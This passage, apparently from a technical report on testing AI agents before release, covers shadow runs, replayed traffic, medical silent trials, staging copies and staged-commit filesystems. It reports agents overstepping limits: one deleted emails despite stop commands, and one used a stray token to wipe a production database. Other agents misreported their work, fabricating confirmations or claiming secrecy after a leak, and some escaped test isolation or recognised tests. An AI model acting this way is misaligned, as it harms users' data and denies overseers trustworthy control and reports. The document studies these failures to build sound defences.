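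A better method is to have an expert judge the disagreements without knowing which model made which decision. Wang (2026), in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM*, did this for an agent that chooses which caregivers to contact about a home-care shift. A small new model matched the production model's recorded decisions in 91.3% of 880 cases. When Wang reran the production model on 150 of its earlier prompts, it repeated its previous answer only 72.7% of the time, so some of the disagreement was probably due to random variation in the production model's answers. A professional scheduler judged all 77 disagreements and preferred the new model's decision in 48.

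The scheduler also judged 115 cases where the models agreed, to catch errors that both models made. After weighting, the new model was slightly more accurate overall (88.8% against 86.6%), but it approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the old model. If a wrong approval does more damage than a wrong rejection, the new model could be the worse choice even though the scheduler sided with it in most disagreements. Our shop should likewise count wrongly paid and wrongly refused refunds separately. Wang relied on a single scheduler, and another might have judged some cases differently.

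Later events can settle some disagreements, as when a manager reverses a refund the following week. GitHub recommends recording the source of each correction, including whether it was a person or an automated process and whether it is trusted. Suppose a nightly script changes every "damaged" order to "returned". If the shop counted those changes as corrections, it would mark the agent wrong on every damaged item. A colleague might also copy a decision from the agent's log, which would make the agent seem to have independent support.

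### The agent never meets the results of its own actions

The main weakness of shadow execution is that the agent's decisions don't change anything. From the second step of a task onwards, it works from a situation that somebody else created. This is what could happen with the broken lamp:

| Step | What the agent reads | What the agent would do | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports a broken lamp | Ask for a photo | Refund $40 at once |
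| 2 | The refund has gone through, and she asks whether to return the lamp | Tell her to keep it | Tell her to keep it |
| 3 | She says thank you | Close the ticket | Close the ticket |

Asking for a photo is a sound decision. In live service, the customer would have sent one, perhaps of a different lamp, and the agent would have had to decide whether to pay. The record doesn't include that decision because steps 2 and 3 belong to a conversation the agent would never have had. So although the record shows two agreements in three steps and no bad refund, it provides no evidence about the step where the agent could have lost the shop money.

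The log can also make a good agent look bad. Suppose the agent proposes a $40 refund for a broken lamp, but the staff send a replacement that also arrives broken. When the customer writes again, the agent finds no refund on the order and proposes one. The log shows two proposed refunds for one lamp, although a live agent would have found its first refund on the order.

The shop can still score each step as a separate decision about the situation the staff left behind, but it can't treat the steps after the first difference as the agent's own run. If the agent has a 90% chance of matching the staff's action at each step, independently of the other steps, it reaches the tenth step without a difference in only 39% of tickets (0.9⁹). Those tickets show the least about what the agent does differently, because they are the ones where it behaves most like the staff.

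### How well such tests predict driving

Researchers on automated driving have studied this problem for years. They call a test open-loop if the software plans from recorded situations, and closed-loop if a simulated car carries out the plan and continues from wherever it ends up. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, says an open-loop test scores the software "under the expert's state distribution", meaning the situations a human driver got into.

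*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) shows how open-loop and closed-loop performance can differ. After half a second of closed-loop simulation, one planner began extrapolating its own small errors and eventually left the road. A rule-based planner had the opposite problem. Its open-loop score was low because it followed the centre of the lane where the human driver had not.

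Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for planners that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Across seven planners, distance from the human driver's path had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance. The planner that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score.

An open-loop score based on collisions, staying on the road and making progress did much better. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. One very cautious planner still fell from third place to fifth, because it lost points in the closed-loop test for driving too slowly. The collision component alone had a correlation of 0.45. Eight planners are a small sample, and the closed-loop test was itself a simulation.

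*iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of its planner and found that better open-loop collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. A possible reason is that real drivers react to a car while recorded ones do not. Customers would also react to an agent, but a shadow record contains only their reactions to the staff.

The driving results support scoring the shop agent's decisions by the harm they would do rather than by how closely they match the staff's, which fits what Stoianov and colleagues saw with their templates. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also suggests a partial remedy. It adds a second stage to the open-loop test, using prepared situations close to where the planner's first decision might have led, and its scores correlate strongly with closed-loop ones. The shop could similarly write a few likely customer replies for each point where the agent and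 staff differ, then score the agent's next decision.

### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals call this kind of test a silent trial. It suits many medical tools because they make one prediction per patient, which can be checked against later events that the tool didn't influence.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) tested a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's score was how often it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data. From August to December 2020, researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children ran it on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors. It scored 0.50 on 523 kidney observations from 150 patients and classed every kidney as needing surgery.

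The team first suspected differences in age and in the mix of left and right kidneys, but adjusting for these raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images, but the new ones were PNG files. Converting them to JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients, where it scored 0.91. The second result is better evidence because the team had used the first trial's data to find the fix. In the second trial, the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

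The original test had missed the fault because its images had all gone through the same processing. A shop could miss a fault in a similar way if its developers test an agent on tidy text but customers send forwarded emails and screenshots.

A silent trial cannot show whether patients do better when doctors act on the predictions. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring an outcome closely related to the one that matters, and using other methods to estimate the effect of acting on the predictions. Hospitals also run silent trials very differently. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines for these trials and large differences in how researchers measured success.

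### Replaying production traffic

A developer with enough stored inputs can run a new model on them instead of waiting for new ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They kept each conversation up to a user's message and had a new model replace the old model's reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often each would occur after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

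OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of behaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts were fixed in advance, the replay was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, when the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher.

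Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic to find the source of the errors. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay system and the live one. If the two systems had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A team that already has a live agent can do the same check by running that agent in its shadow system. If the agent's error rates there differ from its live error rates, the team should fix the shadow system before using it to judge a new agent.

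Replayed conversations are better than invented test cases in one respect: models are less likely to recognise them as tests, which may change how they behave. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, but it recognised nearly every conventional test. A shadow run could lose this advantage if the harness responds to a refund call by saying that no money moved, since the agent could then infer that it is being tested.

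The ChatGPT replays covered only one reply per conversation, so they avoided the lamp problem by never reaching step 2. Agents that use tools are harder to replay, since giving an unreleased model live tools could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. For about 120,000 coding-agent runs by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tool results, with access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only network services. A judging model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%. However, a simulated result can look real and still be wrong, and Saban and colleagues found that models often mispredict what software will return.

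### What a clean record proves

Suppose the shop checks *n* independent decisions and finds none harmful. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

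So 300 clean cases support only an upper bound of 1%, and 3,000 support one of 0.1%. At 200 tickets a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean one harmful decision every five days on average. If the shop finds one harmful decision, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 cases. If a developer then changes the agent to fix the error, the count starts again because the earlier cases tested a different version.

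A short clean run can happen by luck. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, required 100 trials without a safety abort, but a skill that aborts 1% of the time would pass that test 37% of the time. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a shadow run of a monitor that looks for fabricated content in an agent's output. On the first day, the monitor raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that repeated across about ten sources. The developer fixed the rule, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. This result is useful because the error would have recurred daily, but it only shows that false alarms occur on fewer than about 11% of days. It doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

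The number *n* should include only decisions of the relevant kind that somebody checked for harm, so it is often smaller than it looks. If 30 of 3,000 tickets involve gift cards, the bound for gift cards is about 10%. Fifty complaints about the same faulty batch of lamps do not count as 50 independent cases, nor do ten steps from one ticket count as ten. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful decisions, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

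Most shops handle too few tickets to test for rare, severe errors. To support a claim that the agent leaks a customer's address in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tickets, a shop would need 300,000 clean tickets, which would take more than four years at 200 a day. *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (2024) cites an estimate that it would take 6.6 billion test kilometres to prove a motorway autopilot as safe as a human driver. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states that for any fixed limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is uninformative. Testers can measure rarer errors by including more of the risky cases and correcting for that choice, as Williams and colleagues propose,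 but they have to know which cases are risky.

All these bounds assume that future cases will resemble those in the sample. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that its own bounds on agent risk depend on similar assumptions, which audits do not test. A shadow run in March, for example, contains no Christmas orders. It probably also contains few attacks on the agent, since thieves have little reason to study a system that cannot pay them. Once the agent starts issuing refunds, they may try many wordings until one works.

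### Which side effects a shadow run reveals

Once the run ends and the agent goes live, the only protection left is what the shop has learned and fixed.

| Class | What a shadow run can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local, reversible | A habit of overwriting the wrong notes | An occasional slip |
| 2. Shared, hard to undo | Frequent merging of the wrong customers | Conflicts with colleagues' later edits |
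| 3. Compensation only | Repeated refunds of the wrong amount | Refund decisions that the agent never reaches |
| 4. Irreversible | Private details that often appear in draft emails | A leak that happens once in 100,000 tickets |
| 5. Load and concurrency | Odd inputs, and failures to keep up with live volume | Collisions between real writes |
| 6. Several harmless steps | A bad plan that is visible at the first step | Harm that builds on the agent's own earlier actions |

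A shadow run can still find problems that isolated tests miss. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm, and shadow runs revealed 40% of the faults that had escaped isolated testing. Detecting faults in the write operations themselves requires a target that accepts writes, which a staging environment provides.

### Costs

The shop pays for the agent's computing as well as for staff to do the same work. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) gives a computing cost of $0.34 per reading for an agent that assesses patients' vital signs. At that price, 3,000 tickets would cost about $1,000. Reviewing the results would probably cost more. If the agent and staff disagreed as often as Wang's two models, reviewing the roughly 260 disagreements at ten minutes each would take 44 hours, and checking the agreements would take even longer.

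Live inputs contain personal data, and the shadow log stores a second copy of it. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allowed it, and removed identifying details first. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team that ran an X-ray system in shadow mode also anonymised its data. Our shop can't remove every identifying detail, because the agent needs the customer's address for reviewers to check whether it would have used the right one. The shop can restrict who reads the log and delete entries after review.

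An agent can do harm just by reading. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested medical agents on 100 synthetic patients whose identifying details were tracer markers. The agents sometimes opened protected records without any marker appearing in the answer, and written limits on access reduced the unnecessary reads but did not end them. A reviewer who compares only final decisions would miss these reads, so the log should list every record the agent opened. Other reads have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, a credit check may leave a trace on the customer's file, and a one-time download link may stop working. The shop should block such reads or serve them from a stored copy.

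Shadow runs also take calendar time, though no customer has to wait for them. At 200 tickets a day, 3,000 cases take 15 days, and some complaints about wrong decisions will arrive weeks later. Hospitals often need longer. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a silent run at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital took six months to cover 1,052 admissions. Approval can add to the wait. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says silent studies typically still need an ethics review, though often a faster one. The underlying model may also change during a long run. If the shop's supplier replaces it on day 14, the results from the 2,800 tickets already collected will be for an agent the shop no longer uses.

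## Staging environments: carrying out the action on a copy

In a shadow run, the agent proposes a refund but never has to deal with the result. In a staging environment, the agent carries out the refund in a copy of the shop, which uses a test account with the payment company, and then continues from the result. A good copy takes a lot of work to build and keep up to date, and it gives little protection if the agent can reach the real shop from inside it.

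### Building the copy

The shop's agent makes many of its changes in a database, so developers usually copy the database first. They can export all the data and load it into a second database. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the naive approach, because the copies share no data and quickly use too many resources. Developers can also save a snapshot of the whole database and restore it after each failed attempt, but this too becomes resource-intensive as the data grows. They can instead copy only the relevant rows into a scratch table, but *Zeta-Lite* (2026) notes that this doesn't cover changes to the structure of the tables.

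Newer databases offer branches, which use copy-on-write. A new branch shares the original's data, and the database stores extra data only when the branch changes something. If the shop's database takes up 500 gigabytes, ten full copies need another 5,000 gigabytes, while ten branches that each change 1% of the data need about 50.

Branching systems differ greatly in speed. In tests by Ang and colleagues, Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch and 1,500 times slower at switching between branches, but it added almost no delay to work on the data itself. Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's delays would hardly matter to a team that creates one branch for each test, but they would slow down an agent that tries thousands of alternatives. None of the systems tested could support that kind of work at scale.

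A cloned database also contains things the shop may not want in a test, such as customers' real email addresses, a queue of unsent emails and perhaps the key to the live payment account. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single web request that starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database. If the copy runs its usual background jobs, it may send the queued emails to real customers a second time. The shop should replace the addresses and keys before starting the copy, and direct outgoing mail to a mailbox that only testers can read.

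For services that other companies run, the shop can use a test account or build an imitation. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a joint test of three agents by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, which mostly used imitations. The institutes ran local versions of GitLab (a service for storing code), databases and file systems. This let them choose dates and data to suit each task. They also included a lot of irrelevant material, so the agents had to choose what to read. Slack was too hard to imitate, so they connected the agents to a real workspace, where real users could see whatever the agents posted.

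The agent also needs separate credentials that don't work on the real system, and a network rule that blocks every address the test doesn't require. A live key left in a file is then less dangerous, because the agent can't reach the system that accepts it. Some products make it easy to weaken this separation. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announces isolated virtual machines for agents. Developers can also connect these machines to the private network that holds their existing services and databases, and the protection then depends on which databases are on the network and which credentials the agent has.

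### What a copy shows that a preview cannot

When the agent issues a refund in the copy, the refund tool returns an actual refund number from the test account, which the agent can put in the apology email. When the agent marks an order as damaged and looks it up again, the order is marked as damaged. The harness therefore doesn't have to invent replies, as it would if it intercepted writes. The test account also shows how much the refund tool really pays, even if the tool's preview is out of date.

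A tester can also cause failures in the copy on purpose, such as making the step after a refund fail to see whether the agent pays the refund again when it retries.

In the joint test, each agent attempted 12 routine office, software and customer-service tasks ten times in each institute's environment. The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria, which concerned the handling of sensitive data. But only 15% to 58% of runs met every safety and correctness criterion, depending on the agent, the environment and which institute had designed the tasks.

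In one task, a customer with a late laptop order pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's environment, two of the three agents met every correctness criterion in all ten runs, but neither met all the safety criteria in any run. In another task, a customer whose record contained an internal warning about her asked for a refund. One agent reasoned that it must not mention the warning, but included it in a message to her and then recorded that it had kept the warning secret. A dry run of the refund tool would not have revealed this, because the agent never called the tool.

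Testers should check the state of the copy rather than rely on the agent's account. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked the payment button and reported a confirmation that had never appeared. It then added two flights to a real Google calendar, with a reservation number that no tool had returned.

They should also check that the agent reached the dangerous step. One agent had to summarise software issues without repeating the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The language model that scored the runs rated this one safe, while a human reviewer said it hadn't tested how the agent handled secrets. In one set of results, 19.1% of an agent's safety criteria didn't apply because it never got far enough. If the shop counts such runs as passes, it can mistake a weak agent for a careful one.

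An agent that succeeds on the copy may still act differently on the real system, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the agent has written a script, the shop can run that script on the real database, with the same checks on row counts and record versions that a dry run needs. If the agent has to work through the task again, the run on the copy is only one sample of what it might do.

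### A test inbox that was too small

Copies often contain less data than the real system, and some faults appear only above a certain size. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, found one in February 2026. OpenClaw, an agent that can manage a person's email and calendar, had worked for weeks on her small "toy" inbox, according to her replies in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

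A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness compresses the older text, a process called compaction. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction to wait. The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Her screenshot shows a command to trash everything from before February 15 that was not on a keep list.

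Yue told the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails. She attributed the failure to compaction but wasn't sure that was the full explanation. She had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

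Yue called this a "rookie mistake" (Fortune, 2026), but more weeks with the same test inbox would probably not have helped. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. An agent that reads 100 test emails uses 50,000 tokens and never triggers compaction, however often someone repeats the test. In a real inbox, compaction starts before the 400th email.

A tester could find this fault by adding thousands of old messages to the test inbox and paying for the agent to read them. It would be cheaper to make compaction start at 20,000 tokens in the copy, so that 40 emails are enough. Passing the test still wouldn't make the instruction a dependable safeguard. A rule enforced by the harness would have survived compaction, because it isn't part of the text being compressed. After the incident, the agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must get approval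 before acting, but that rule is also only an instruction to the model.

The shop can avoid the size problem by branching the full database, but the test then includes every customer's personal data. Replacing names and addresses with invented ones reduces the privacy risk. It can also remove the odd entries that cause failures, such as an address with no street number, so the masking program should preserve them in some form.

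### Load, layout and configuration

A copy with one agent and no customers won't produce collisions by itself. Ang and colleagues tested their databases without concurrent users, so a busy system may not match the speeds they measured.

Suppose the agent takes two seconds to check for an earlier refund and pay a new one. A customer sends the same complaint by email and by chat, and the two runs start at random moments within the same minute. The runs overlap only about 7% of the time, so a test of ten trials would miss the double refund about half the time. The tester can force the overlap by pausing the first run after its check and letting the second run pay. This takes a little extra code but no new servers.

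Other faults depend on the volume of traffic, such as when the payment company limits the number of requests per second. They cause timeouts and refused requests at busy times. To find them in advance, the shop has to generate artificial traffic and give the copy enough computing power to handle it. While it runs, a test at full volume needs roughly as much computing power as the live system.

The copy's parts may also be arranged differently, in what is called a different topology. Many large sites write to one main database and read from replicas, which receive each change slightly later. An agent that records a refund and then checks a replica may not find it, and may issue the refund again. This fault never appears in staging with a single database, but it causes occasional repeated actions in the live shop, mostly when the replicas fall behind. A tester can add a replica to staging and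 delay its updates on purpose, though this means paying for another database server.

The copy's configuration can go out of date without anyone noticing. If a manager lowers the live refund limit from $200 to $100 and nobody changes the copy, the agent's $150 refunds will pass in testing but be rejected by the live system. Drift typically shows up this way, as an action that works in staging and fails in production, but it can also hide a fault. If the live limit is raised and the copy keeps the lower one, the copy will block an excessive refund that the live system would pay. The shop can build both systems from the same configuration files and compare their settings every night. Someone still has to investigate the differences, some of which are deliberate.

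The branch's data also gets old, so the shop can replace the branch with a new one, or rebase it if the database allows this. *Zeta-Lite*, a database that runs in a web browser, can move a branch's starting point to the latest data so that the agent doesn't have to start over. Tests that the agent passed before the move may need repeating, because they ran on older records.

### Simulated customers and partner services

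Many developers use a second language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench, a benchmark that includes customer-service tasks. The simulated customers made the tasks easier and inflated the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while real people sometimes expressed dissatisfaction.

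*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark's online-shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so the shop can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

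Simulated customers also make things up. In the joint test, an agent said it couldn't find a flight reservation, and the simulated customer invented a reservation number, flight times and price. The agent continued with the false details. In about 5% of the runs in Singapore's environment, the simulated customer started behaving like an assistant and offered to help the agent. Baek and colleagues reduced the inventions by giving the simulator more information about each task and telling it to keep to that information.

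Real testers avoid much of this but cost more. At 15 minutes per conversation and $20 an hour, each round of 200 conversations costs $1,000 in wages. A shop could use simulated customers after every small change and pay human testers before a major one. The testers should include people who write the way the shop's customers do.

Imitations of other companies' services have similar problems. A test account may approve cards that a bank would refuse, or immediately confirm a transfer that normally takes days. The shop will then see replies in production that never appeared in its tests. It can record those replies and add them to the imitation, but it has to repeat this whenever the other company changes its service.

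The joint test suggests how much the way a copy is built can affect results. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent was fully correct in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's environment, the best result of the three, but in 35.0% of runs in Korea's environment, the worst result. The imitation services may explain only part of the change, because the environments also differed in their limits on run length and in how the agent talked to the simulated customer. Still, a shop that compares two models in a single staging environment could choose the wrong one.

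### Agents that recognise a simulation

Agents may behave differently when they notice they are in a test. In the joint test, agents rarely showed explicit signs of noticing, and only in the flight-booking task. After a card error, one agent said the website looked like a demo and searched for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, reasoned that it was in a test environment, made up a reservation and added it to the calendar. These runs don't show what either agent would have done on a site it believed was real.

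Agents may recognize tests more often than such remarks suggest, because they can treat a situation as a test without writing this down, and GPT-5.2 easily spotted conventional tests in OpenAI's replay study. An agent that suspects a test might take less care with money it thinks is imaginary, or more care if it expects to be graded. Testers can search the transcripts for words such as "demo" and "test environment" and score those runs separately.

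Baek and colleagues tried to keep agents from recognizing the copy by using plausible data and disguising local addresses and file paths. But a copy that looks exactly like the real system is easier to confuse with it. The shop should therefore use credentials and network rules to separate the two, rather than rely on the agent to notice the word "staging" in a name.

### PocketOS and the token that worked everywhere

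PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies and keeps its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent found credentials that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It looked for an API token, a code that authorises requests from programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

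The volume had the same name in staging and production. The agent's deletion request took nine seconds to remove the production database, which held the rental companies' reservations and new customer sign-ups. Crane said there had been no request for confirmation (Euronews, *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, 2026).

The token was meant only for simple jobs such as managing web domains, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Abdelwahab confirms in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway would have rejected the request if the token had worked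 only in staging.

Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* quotes the agent's later statement that it had guessed instead of checking and had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes work across environments. The statement may be accurate, but a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't describe the real cause. The token's excessive access is better established and easier to fix.

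Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, so a customer could change their mind, but its API, which programs use, deleted the volume immediately. The same request made the backups look unavailable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), PocketOS first heard that Railway couldn't recover the data, but Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back.

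Railway then added the 48-hour delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. This moves the commit point to two days after the request, so Railway has to store the data a little longer. Somebody still has to notice the mistake within those two days, and the application may stop working until the deletion is cancelled. The delay protects the data only if the agent's token can't override it. A shop could similarly hold each refund for an hour before sending it to the payment company, but its customers would wait an hour longer for their money.

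Backups are a less certain remedy. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

A copy protects the real system only if the agent can't get out of the copy. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents that should have stayed isolated in a test broke into outside systems, driven largely by beliefs about how the test would score them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

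The shop can check for simpler escape routes before it gives an agent access. A developer logs in to the staging machine with the agent's permissions, searches every readable file for keys, and tries each key on a harmless request to the live system, such as listing its volumes. The developer also tries to connect directly to the live database and to an outside website. All these attempts should fail. The shop can automate these checks and run them every night, since a colleague may add a new key at any time.

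### Side effects that staging catches, and its running costs

The joint test measured the handling of sensitive data and did not cover all six classes of side effect. The table is therefore based on what a well-isolated copy makes visible, on the assumption that someone examines the results.

| Class | What a test on a copy can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Local, reversible | Wrong edits, including those made inside a script | Faults that depend on files missing from the copy |
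| 2. Shared, hard to undo | Damage to linked records | Conflicts with edits that colleagues make only in the real system |
| 3. Compensation only | Faults in the refund code, and double payments after a retry | Rules that the test account doesn't apply |
| 4. Irreversible | A wrong recipient or a leaked address in the test mailbox | Leaks of details that masking has removed |
| 5. Load and concurrency | Collisions that a tester forces | Failures at volumes that the copy never reaches |
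| 6. Several harmless steps | Harm that builds on the agent's own earlier actions | Tricks that no tester or simulated customer tries |

Staging adds no delay for customers if the shop tests the agent before releasing it. In the joint test, average run times ranged from 28 seconds to about 13 minutes, depending on the agent, task and environment. A shop with 30 test tasks that runs each one ten times, at three minutes a run, needs 15 hours of agent time for every new version. Ten copies running side by side would cut the wait to an hour and a half. But if the shop tries each action on a copy before carrying it out, the customer has to wait for that test as well.

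## Holding changes in a private layer until they are accepted

In a staged commit, the agent runs its commands once, against the real data, but its writes go into a private layer that nobody else can see. A person or a program then reviews the changes and either commits them, so that they take effect, or aborts and discards them. The reviewer therefore approves the finished result, whereas with a staging environment the reviewer approves a method that worked on a copy and that the agent must then repeat on the real system.

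### How the private layer works

*Overlay Filesystem* (Brown) describes Linux's version, which places an empty upper layer over a lower layer of existing files and shows programs the two combined. The agent reads files it hasn't changed from the lower layer. The first time it opens one of those files for writing, the system copies the file to the upper layer, and the agent edits the copy. Database branches use the same copy-on-write method. If the agent deletes a file, the system keeps the original and puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer to hide the file from the agent.

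YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built after studying 290 reports of file damage, also records every change in a journal. When the agent finishes, a program replays the journal, compares the result with the original files and shows the user the net changes. In one example, a program empties file x, writes new text into it, deletes file y, renames x to y, creates a new folder and moves an old folder into it. The user sees that the old folder has moved, x is gone and y has changed.

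The journal also marks a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what that command changed and return to an earlier state. The agent can't commit or abort, because YoloFS accepts those decisions only from the user.

The review does little good if the agent can keep making changes after the user has read the list. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, records the changes in a manifest before a commit and applies them only if they still match the manifest.

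### Permission to read, and the YoloFS tests

Users can review an agent's writes before accepting them, but once the agent has read a password, a later review can't undo the exposure. YoloFS therefore lets the user set a rule for each path: allow everything, allow only reading, ask before writing, ask before any access, or deny. A rule for a folder covers its contents unless a more specific rule applies. When a command reaches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the user which file it is trying to access. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies the request.

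The rule applies no matter which program opens the file. For example, if an agent builds a project containing a malicious component whose script tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS would prompt the user about access to the key. A prompt about the command would show only `cargo build`, which looks routine.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Anthropic's Claude Code on 11 routine tasks, such as formatting or packaging a project, in which the command also destroyed files. The destructive code was sometimes visible in a short script and sometimes hidden behind several scripts or inside a compiled program. After each command, YoloFS gave the agent a list of changed files, without telling it to look for damage. In 8 of the 11 tasks, the agent noticed the damage and restored the previous snapshot. For example, when a formatter deleted two documentation files, the agent undid the command,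 read the script and called it destructive.

In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, an installer reset two configuration files, and a repair tool overwrote two settings files. The agent accepted all three results. The changes remained in the private layer, so a user could still have rejected them. However, a program played the user in these tests, and nobody measured whether real people would notice the damage. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a deleted file easier to notice than in a large project, where one command can change thousands of files.

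Without YoloFS, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each avoided the damage in only one task. Google's Gemini did damage in nine tasks and failed to run the command in the other two. OpenAI's Codex asked each time whether it could run the command outside its sandbox (a restricted area for running programs), but it named only the command, not the files the command would destroy.

A second test used 112 harmless tasks, each a single operation such as copying, searching or deleting, inside or outside the project folder.

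| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| User interactions per task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Most of the reduction in prompts compared with plain Claude Code came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user and Claude Code did so 0.8 times per task. Codex interrupted the user as rarely as YoloFS. The count excludes the final review that YoloFS adds to every session. In a long session, one review could replace dozens of prompts, but tasks with a single operation can't show how large that reduction would be.

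### An outbox for effects outside the computer

YoloFS holds back only file changes, so an email the agent sends from inside it goes out at once. Cordon keeps file changes in a private layer and also holds messages, web requests and calls to other companies' services in an outbox. Each outbox entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it depends on and whether anybody has authorised it. When the agent finishes the whole task, Cordon checks the file changes and the outbox together.

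Chen and colleagues write the condition for a commit as

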